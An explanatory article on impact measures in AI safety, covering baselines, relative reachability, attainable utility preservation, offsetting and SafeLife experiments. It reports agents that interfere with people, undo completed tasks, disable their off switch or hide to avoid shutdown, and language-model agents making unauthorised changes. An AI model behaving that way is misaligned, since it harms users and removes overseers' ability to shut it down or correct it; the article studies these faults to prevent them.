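# Impact measures in AI safety and limits on what learned representations can express

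## What are impact measures, and what is an expressive representation?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system has changed the world, or has changed what it will be able to do there later. AI safety researchers devised these measures to deal with side effects, which are changes a system makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. Designers can multiply the number by a weight and subtract the result, called an impact penalty, from the score the system learns to maximise. A system trained with this penalty tends to complete its task while changing little else, but the penalty can also discourage useful work that requires large changes.

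### A robot, a room and a vase

Most work on impact measures uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Each step also brings a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number indicating how well the agent is performing. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible.

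Suppose a household robot has to cross a living room to reach a door. A state is the arrangement of the robot and the furniture at one moment. The actions are a step in any direction or doing nothing, which the literature calls a no-op. The owner gives the robot ten points for arriving, minus one for each second the crossing takes. A vase stands on the straight line to the door. The straight route takes four seconds, breaks the vase and earns six points, while the route around the vase takes six seconds and earns four. A robot that has learned its task well will break the vase without malfunctioning, because the straight route is two seconds faster and the reward has no term for vases.

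The owner could add a penalty for breaking vases. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that a similar robot carrying a box might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption in advance. Any damage the designer leaves off the list carries no penalty, so the agent will do any amount of it for even a tiny gain on the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, accepted that hand-written penalties can be enough for an agent with a narrow range of surroundings, but doubted that the method would scale to complex ones because it takes so much human input.

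Existing AI systems also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs in which 11 large language models worked through 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The model changed something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure includes tasks that were ambiguous on purpose, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The model should have asked the user what they meant, but the scoring treated the goal of those tasks as met whatever it did. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark's designers could list the permitted changes for each task because they had built every mailbox and calendar themselves, but nobody has such a list for an everyday setting such as a living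 room.

### Penalising change in general

Amodei and colleagues suggested avoiding the list by penalising "change to the environment" as such. They thought this might work for two reasons. First, side effects are similar across very different jobs (knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot cleans or paints), so a solution found for one task might carry over to another. Second, random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They wanted an agent that prefers the less disruptive of two ways to reach its goal, or that works within a limited "budget" of impact, rather than one that has no impact at all.

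Most later proposals share a common form:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily impact counts relative to the task. To see its effect, suppose an impact measure gives the straight route through the vase a score of 5, the route around it a score of 1 (the robot has still moved and pressed down the carpet), and standing still a score of 0.

| What the robot does | Task reward | Impact | Total, impact weight λ = 0.1 | Total, impact weight λ = 1 | Total, impact weight λ = 5 |
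|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the vase | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | −19 |
| Walks round it | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3 | −1 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the impact weight is useful between 0.5 and 4. Below that range, the penalty is too small to outweigh saving two seconds, so the robot breaks the vase. Above it, the penalty for even a harmless walk exceeds the reward, so the robot stays where it is.

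A penalty is more flexible than a prohibition. Krakovna and colleagues compared the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A rule against all irreversible change would forbid the omelette even when someone wanted one. If irreversible change is penalized instead, the large reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The measure does not have to identify which effects the owner intended, because only the relative sizes of the reward and the penalty separate the two cases. A large enough task reward would therefore outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted an upper limit on the task reward but not on the penalty.

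Choosing the impact weight is harder than it looks from the table. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They judged this unsafe because nobody knows beforehand how wide the range of useful weights is, and a single reduction might skip that range and take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may also be no useful range at all. For example, if a sofa blocks the way round the vase, the robot stands still at every weight above 1.2 and breaks the vase at every weight below it.

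In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) were more hopeful about gradually lowering the impact weight, λ, based on experiments in small simulated grid worlds. They loosely interpreted λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Their experiments also include a clear case of λ being set too high. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which put every other goal out of reach and so incurred a penalty of exactly λ. The net reward was 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

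### Early history

Stuart Armstrong raised the problem on the web forum LessWrong in 2012, in a post called *The mathematics of reduced impact*, using the example of an AI that fills the universe with paper clips. Critics found flaws in the early suggestions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Low impact* that they were "mostly shot down", but he counted this as progress. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015 but put online in 2017, formalised the idea and proposed comparing the world with the AI switched on to the world in which it never was. Amodei and colleagues then presented the problem to machine-learning researchers as one they could start experimenting on. Two measures followed that researchers could run on actual learning agents. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues at the company DeepMind introduced relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder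 to reach. Turner and colleagues generalised it in 2019 and 2020 as attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner and Multicore name these two as the main lines of research in their online reference entry *Impact Regularization*, and Naiff and Goel (2023) later reviewed the whole field in *Low-impact agency*.

The basic method is still in use. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant one another favours that can damage an absent team's work. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps. Part of the gain in safety came from helping less. The share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points.

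### Representations and what they can tell apart

Any measure of change depends on how someone describes the thing that changes. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant feature of the room or as an endless series of changes. A model stores information about its input or its world in an internal description called a representation, which is usually a vector (an ordered list of numbers).

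Engineers once designed such codes largely by hand, for example by deciding which properties of an image a program should record. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, surveyed methods that let a model learn its own code from data. In a language model, the code sits between the input words and the output words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as long lists of numbers, called activations, that people cannot easily decode. Training determines what the numbers represent.

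A bottleneck is a narrow stage that all information passing between two parts of a system must go through. If the robot's camera software can send its steering software only three yes-or-no digits, those digits are all the steering software can use from the camera. A bottleneck can also consist of ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words alone, so the second model has to guess whatever the description leaves out.

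Expressiveness is how many different things a representation can tell apart, and how finely. Suppose the robot's three digits record whether something lies in the path, whether the door is open and whether a person is in the room. Each digit has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible codes, and the robot can distinguish at most eight situations. A ninth has to share a code with one of the others. If a vase and a sleeping cat on the floor produce the same three digits, no further training of the steering software will make the robot treat them differently. A fourth digit would allow sixteen codes, and in general *n* digits allow 2ⁿ. The designers could also use all three digits for a single quantity, such as the distance to the vase in eight steps. The code would then give more detail about the vase but no longer record whether the door is open.

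Expressiveness depends on more than size. Bengio and colleagues assess it by comparing the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that a representation needs with the number of kinds of input it can distinguish. Eight lamps can signal eight things if exactly one is lit at a time, but 256 if each switches on and off independently. Many older methods, including standard clustering, work like the lamps lit one at a time, while neural networks work more like the independent lamps. This is a large part of why Bengio and colleagues call good learned representations expressive. These counts are maximums, and a model that could use 256 codes may use only a dozen by the end of training.

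### Two separate claims

Impact penalties and expressiveness meet in two claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that penalising impact narrows what an agent learns to represent. For example, a robot that avoids the dining room because of a heavy impact penalty may never learn to tell the objects in it apart. A drop in performance would not establish this causal claim. A robot that walks round a vase takes longer than one that walks into it, but it may well have the richer representation, because it has to register the vase to avoid it. Evidence would have to come from comparing what agents trained with and without the penalty can distinguish, or what else they can learn to do with their representations.

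The other claim is that penalising the length of a representation resembles penalising impact, a comparison Paul Bricman drew in 2022 when discussing how to make a model's internal states readable to people. A length penalty grows with the number of symbols used to write a representation down. It restricts the code directly, since each binary digit removed from a full code halves the number of things the code can tell apart. An impact penalty applies to what the agent does to its surroundings and sets no limit on the code. The two are alike in that designers accept a less able system in exchange for one that is safer or easier to oversee. That comparison could be fair even if impact penalties leave representations untouched. Proof that impact penalties do narrow representations would not settle whether the two trade-offs are similar, which depends on how much ability is lost and how much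 safety is gained in each.

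## How do impact measures decide what counts as impact?

The impact scores in the living-room table, 5 for walking through the vase and 1 for walking round it, were only illustrations. To compute a real score, a designer needs a state to compare the room with and a formula that turns the difference into a number. Krakovna and colleagues treat these as separate choices, which they call the baseline and the deviation measure. The impact that λ multiplies is d(s; b), where d is the deviation measure, s the actual state and b the baseline. Separating the choices lets researchers trace an agent's bad behaviour to one of them. A poor baseline can even lead an agent to do harm it would not have done without the penalty.

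### Comparing with the start

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This works well in the living room, where only the robot moves and so any difference at the end is caused by the robot. But most places change by themselves. Turner and colleagues point out that the hands of a clock move, for example. A penalty on every difference from the starting state covers those changes too, so the agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes that people or natural processes would have caused.

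Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state of the room that includes it. So an agent penalized for options lost since the start takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. An agent with no impact penalty has no reason to touch the dish. In a note to her 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna added that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from using up options.

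### Comparing with doing nothing

The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. This baseline is a looser version of Armstrong and Levinstein's, which was a world where the AI never turned on. To make that a real possibility with its own probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it. Later researchers mostly use an agent that is present but takes the no-op action at every step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the two baselines are not quite the same, since even an idle machine can affect its surroundings.

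The inaction baseline has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with a vase on a similar belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off before it falls from the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step that the rescued vase stays intact, and 18 of the episode's 20 steps remain after the rescue. An agent that then leaves the vase alone finishes with 50 − 18 = 32 points, while one that puts it straight back on the belt, where it breaks, finishes with nearly 50. Collecting the reward for a task and then undoing the result is called offsetting.

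Turner and colleagues responded by updating the baseline at each step. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest step alone. Once the vase is off the belt, it is also off the belt in the baseline, so leaving it there adds no penalty. The measure penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

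But this baseline misses delayed consequences. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole. It breaks on a later step, and it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. The baseline therefore includes the breakage, and the agent is not penalized for it.

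Impact measures can account for delayed effects by using inaction rollouts. An inaction rollout is a forecast of what will happen from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares them. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second, so the measure penalizes the drop itself. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future moment, which leaves out anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues average over all future steps, giving the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor slightly below 1. Later effects therefore get less weight, but never zero.

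### Reachability

The other choice is the deviation measure. A plain distance between two states is a poor one, because it gives the same penalty for breaking a vase as for saving one that would have broken, as Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, pointed out. Breaking the vase is worse because nobody can reverse it. Krakovna and colleagues capture this with reachability, which they define for any two states x and y as

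R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance stops mattering and R is the agent's best chance of ever getting there. This version is called undiscounted reachability.

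The unreachability measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

The unreachability measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. If the agent starts in a room full of intact vases, breaking one vase scores 1, and so does breaking a hundred. If the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs, the agent has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna called this the "what the hell effect".

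Relative reachability avoids the problem by taking every possible state into account:

d(s; b) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is how much harder y is to reach now than it would be from the baseline, or 0 if y is easier to reach. The penalty is the average of these terms, so it grows as the agent makes more states harder to reach.

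Discounting determines whether a reachability measure counts repairable damage as impact. Suppose a robot can mend a broken vase, but the repair takes 100 steps. Without discounting, the measure gives no penalty for breaking the vase, because the robot can still eventually reach every state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, breaking the vase lowers the reachability of a state with the vase intact from nearly 1 to about 0.37, so the robot has a reason to avoid breaking it.

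### Attainable utility

Relative reachability requires a number for every pair of states, which is a trillion numbers in a world with a million states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a much smaller set of goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which are scores for goals other than the task. For each auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total, discounted over time, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal, as well as possible. Turner and colleagues define

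PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

reward = task reward − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The formula uses the stepwise baseline because it compares each action with the no-op. SCALE is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, no-op), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing by this sum makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP from grid worlds to the larger game SafeLife and replaced SCALE with the number of auxiliary rewards.

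The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random for most of their grid-world experiments, and as few as five were enough. They explain this by saying that the abilities to achieve different goals are connected. For example, someone who goes hiking cannot reach the airport as quickly, and a robot that wrecks a machine hampers every goal that needs the machine. An action that damages the goal people have in mind will therefore usually affect some of the random ones too.

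The vertical bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that an agent will be switched off in two steps if it does nothing. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so hiding from its operators raises its auxiliary totals far above the baseline. AUP heavily penalises this increase, which a penalty on losses alone would not cover. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also obstruct changes that people want.

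Krakovna and colleagues wrote down a general form, the value-difference measure, that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility:

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ × f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) )

Here x ranges over a list of things worth being able to do, Vₓ is how well the agent can do x from a given state, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
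|---|---|---|
| x | each possible state | each auxiliary reward |
| Vₓ | reachability of the state | highest total the agent can attain |
| wₓ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of auxiliary rewards |
| f(z) | max(z, 0): losses only | \|z\|: losses and gains |

Designers can combine the entries, for instance by also penalising gains in reachability. They can also give more weight to states that people value more, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning these weights from human feedback.

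### Two vases in a room

Suppose a robot can stand in any of four positions in a room with two vases, each intact or broken, giving 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The robot can walk freely between the positions, but nobody can mend a vase. The baseline is the room with both vases intact, and reachability is undiscounted, so walking distance does not matter.

At first the robot can reach all 16 states. When it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 8 states in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 8/16 = 0.5. When it breaks both, it can reach only 4 states and the penalty is 12/16 = 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, because the robot can't get back to a room with two intact vases. For AUP, suppose a single auxiliary reward gives one point for each vase still intact when the job ends. The most the robot can get is 2 at first, 1 after it breaks one vase and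 0 after it breaks both, so the change is 1 for one broken vase and 2 for two.

| | No vase broken | One broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| States still within reach | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Unreachability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| AUP, change in attainable reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AUP, divided by SCALE (here 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Relative reachability rises by only 0.25 for the second vase, because each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach. In a room with more vases, the penalty after k breakages is 1 − (½)ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds about 0.001. A robot that has already broken ten therefore has almost no reason to avoid breaking the eleventh, and the "what the hell effect" returns in a weaker form. AUP adds 1 for every broken vase, but only because the auxiliary reward counts vases. If it rewarded standing by the door instead, the robot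 could break both vases without penalty. All three measures give 0 if the state description leaves out the vases.

Relative reachability also depends on which vase breaks. Suppose the left-hand vase was about to fall by itself, and the robot saves it but breaks the right-hand one. The robot can then reach 8 states, the same number as if it had done nothing. But it can no longer reach the 4 states with the left-hand vase broken and the right-hand one intact, so the penalty is 4/16 = 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar argument against empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the broken vase.

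### The grid-world tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each deviation measure in three small worlds: the sushi belt, the vase on the belt, and a world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways to a place from which it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement.

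Simple learning agents were trained for 10,000 episodes with 20 random seeds and scored on what the designers wanted, though the agents never observed this score. Eight impact weights were tried for each combination and the one with the best score was kept, which designers outside a laboratory cannot do.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
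| Starting state | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted and losses only | pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | fail, or mixed if losses only | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
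| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because both routes are irreversible, so both score 1. It passed the sushi belt test with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect what the agent does with the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* summarises a DeepMind post that describes the measure as avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

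Relative reachability and attainable utility passed every test with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed with the inaction baseline, if it penalised only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalise the rescue, and the agent has no reason to offset it. For the same reason, it doesn't penalise any disruption that the agent could eventually reverse.

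Turner and colleagues ran a similar study in five grid worlds, changing one feature of AUP at a time. The full version, with rollouts, passed all five. With a starting-state baseline, the agent interfered by blocking a pallet on its way to a person. With an inaction baseline, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled its off switch. The original version of relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well. The results support AUP's baseline and its penalty on gains more than they support using auxiliary rewards instead of reachability.

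The off-switch test also shows how much rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in these experiments. If the agent disables the switch now, it can expect a total of 250. If it waits one step, it can still expect 249, because it could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with the state in which the agent has shut down. The version of AUP without rollouts did disable the switch.

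The two studies' results matched almost everywhere, although different teams wrote the code. The exception was the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world, where Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone and Turner and colleagues' agent did not. All these worlds are tiny, and each tests for a fault the researchers already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these faults as a "bare minimum" and say there may be others.

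### Future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to match people's intuitions. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried to justify it by proposing that side effects matter because people will later want other things done in the same place. On this view, a broken vase is a loss to anyone who later wants to put flowers in it, but it would be harmless if nobody needed the room again.

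Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a bonus for staying able to do an unknown next task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. An agent that could get there in n steps earns γⁿ. This bonus alone gives the agent a reason to stop a person from eating sushi, because eating it makes every sushi-related task impossible. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far and would need n′ steps for the same task. The bonus arrives only when both have reached the target, so it is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. If the person would have eaten the sushi had the agent done nothing, the idle agent can never finish a sushi task, so the real agent's bonus for that task is 0 even if it takes the dish away.

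In a deterministic environment, the bonus the agent forgoes on each task is max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0). Relative reachability adds up the same term, so the two methods create the same incentives.

The paper also defined interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of the bonus than doing nothing would. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance. The right baseline is harder to determine when chance is involved. If a person walks in and knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and leave the vase alone on the others. The baseline therefore depends on what was going to happen on that particular occasion, and only a simulator can provide that information.

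In tests on the sushi, vase and box worlds, the exact version of the method caused no side effects and no interference. It also worked in a puzzle where the agent collects two coins among two boxes, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled the larger puzzle and left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

### What counts as doing nothing?

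The future-tasks paper also reversed its authors' earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline instead compares the result with a house whose door never opened, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

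Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means to its task, but it should not undo the rescue of a vase when the rescue was the goal. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to distinguish between them. If the agent earns points for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than only once for lifting it off the belt, it has no incentive to put the vase back.

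Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and that the field needed a new baseline.

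Doing nothing is also hard to define outside a grid world. If an agent is driving along a winding road, a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in the original paper that a stepwise penalty would then let the agent spill coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy. The future-tasks paper holds that it should be whatever happens by default, good or bad, because the baseline is meant to separate what the agent caused from what it did not. The driving example is a problem for this view, because the default there is a crash, which nobody would accept as a standard for the agent's conduct. But someone who knows about driving would have to supply the safe policy, and impact measures were meant to spare designers that kind of work.

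Krakovna told AXRP that she was not satisfied with any existing baseline. The inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because the world in which it never acted drifts further from the real one. She was more confident about deviation measures, and expected the best impact measure to involve changes in the available options in some way. But researchers have continued to use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes a scenario without action as the usual reference point in work on side effects.

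*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences but lets any set of overseers supply the scores, including smaller language models and simple rule-based critics. An action has a low penalty if every overseer scores it about the same as the baseline action, even if the overseers disagree about which action would be best. The paper also lets the designer choose the baseline action for each state. It can be a no-op or the action that does the least harm on some known scale, which in a moving car might be to keep following the road.

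## How much capability does an impact penalty cost?

After choosing a baseline and a deviation measure, a designer still has to choose the impact weight λ. If λ is too large, the agent abandons its task, and simple algebra gives the threshold at which this happens.

### The weight at which an agent stops acting

Take any plan the agent could follow. Let G be the extra task reward the plan earns compared with doing nothing, and let I be its impact. With an inaction baseline, doing nothing has an impact of zero, so the plan beats doing nothing only if

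G − λ × I > 0, which means λ < G / I

Each plan has its own limit, G / I. The agent does nothing once λ reaches the highest of them:

do-nothing threshold = the largest G / I over all available plans

In the living room, the limit is 6 / 5 = 1.2 for walking through the vase and 4 / 1 = 4 for walking round it. The threshold is therefore 4, or 1.2 if a sofa blocks the way round. A useful plan with no impact has no limit, so no weight would stop the agent from following it.

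Below the threshold, λ works like a price. Suppose the agent would earn R₀ with impact I₀ if there were no penalty, and earns R with impact I when the impact weight is λ. Because it prefers the second plan at that weight, R − λI must be at least R₀ − λI₀. Rearranging gives

R₀ − R ≤ λ × (I₀ − I)

The agent never gives up more than λ points of task reward for each unit of impact it avoids. At λ = 1, the robot gives up 2 points to walk around the vase and avoids 4 units of impact, which is half a point per unit. The bound assumes that the agent finds the best available plan, which trained agents often fail to do.

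Harmless impact can lower the threshold too. Lindner and colleagues point out that in many real environments a small disturbance grows into a large difference, so just moving around may change the weather. Suppose such effects add 3 units of impact to either route across the living room. The robot still needs a weight above 0.5 to prefer the way round, because the difference between the two routes has not changed. But the threshold above which it stays where it is instead of taking the way round falls from 4 to 4 / (1 + 3) = 1. If the extra impact is 7 units, that threshold falls to 0.5, and the robot either breaks the vase or stays where it is, whatever the weight.

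The better an agent forecasts, the more of these differences it detects and the stronger its incentive to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues advise against making agents worse at forecasting, since an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them. They prefer an impact measure that distinguishes a change in the weather from a hurricane.

### A shortcut and an omelette

A single impact weight, λ, has to work for every task the robot does. Suppose each breakage has an impact of 0.5, whatever breaks, so the penalty is 0.5λ. Taking a shortcut through a vase gains the robot 0.2 points, so λ must be above 0.4 to protect the vase. Making an omelette gains 1 point but requires breaking an egg, so λ must be below 2 for the robot to make it. Any weight between 0.4 and 2 gives the right behaviour in both cases.

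Now suppose the robot is in more of a hurry, and the shortcut saves 1.2 points.

| | Gain from breaking | Penalty | The robot breaks it if | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, shortcut saves 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5λ | λ is below 0.4 | leave it whole |
| Egg for an omelette | 1 | 0.5λ | λ is below 2 | break it |
| Vase, shortcut saves 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5λ | λ is below 2.4 | leave it whole |

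Protecting the vase now requires a weight above 2.4, and making the omelette still requires one below 2, so no single λ achieves both. Weights between 2 and 2.4 are the worst choice because the robot breaks the vase and doesn't make the omelette.

One penalty weight can work for a whole set of jobs only if every change the owner wants brings more reward per unit of impact than any change the owner doesn't want. A designer could fix this example by giving less reward for speed, or by counting a vase as a larger impact than an egg. Both fixes require the designer to think of the vase beforehand, which a general penalty on change was supposed to make unnecessary.

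Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where tuning the penalty weight λ cannot help either. The AI system running the plant earns reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose it can choose between two reactions that each make goods worth 10 points, one releasing 2 kilograms of toxic waste and the other 5 kilograms of oxygen. When λ is between 0 and 5, the penalty steers the system towards the more harmful toxic reaction, because that reaction releases less waste. When λ is above 5, the system shuts the plant down and produces nothing.

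### A simple penalty in SafeLife

These examples use invented numbers. Researchers have obtained measured ones from SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced to test whether agents cause side effects in a large and changeable world. The game takes place on a grid whose cells are alive or dead and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Disturbing one cell can therefore cause changes far across the board.

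The agent moves around the grid and adds or removes living cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue area or one point for each red cell it removes, plus a point for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are often in the way and easily damaged. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the green cells after the agent's run with the green cells on a board where it had done nothing. A score of 0 means no disturbance. The agents never received this score during training.

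Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately used a simple penalty that counts differences from a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ points for each cell that changed from its starting state and got them back if it restored the cell. They expected this penalty to do badly wherever the board changes by itself. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task.

| Task | Impact weight λ | Performance | Side effects on green cells |
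|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64.0% of levels | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% of levels | 0.65 |
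| | 0.2 | 3.4% of levels | 0.75 |

On static boards, the penalty had roughly the effect that the algebra predicts. At λ = 1, agents that created patterns performed an eighth worse than agents with no penalty and caused 40% fewer side effects. Agents that removed patterns performed 8% worse and caused 30% fewer. Doubling λ reduced side effects further, but performance was then 44% below the no-penalty level for creating patterns and 30% below it for removing them. Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise for both tasks, though they still called the agents' safety "quite poor".

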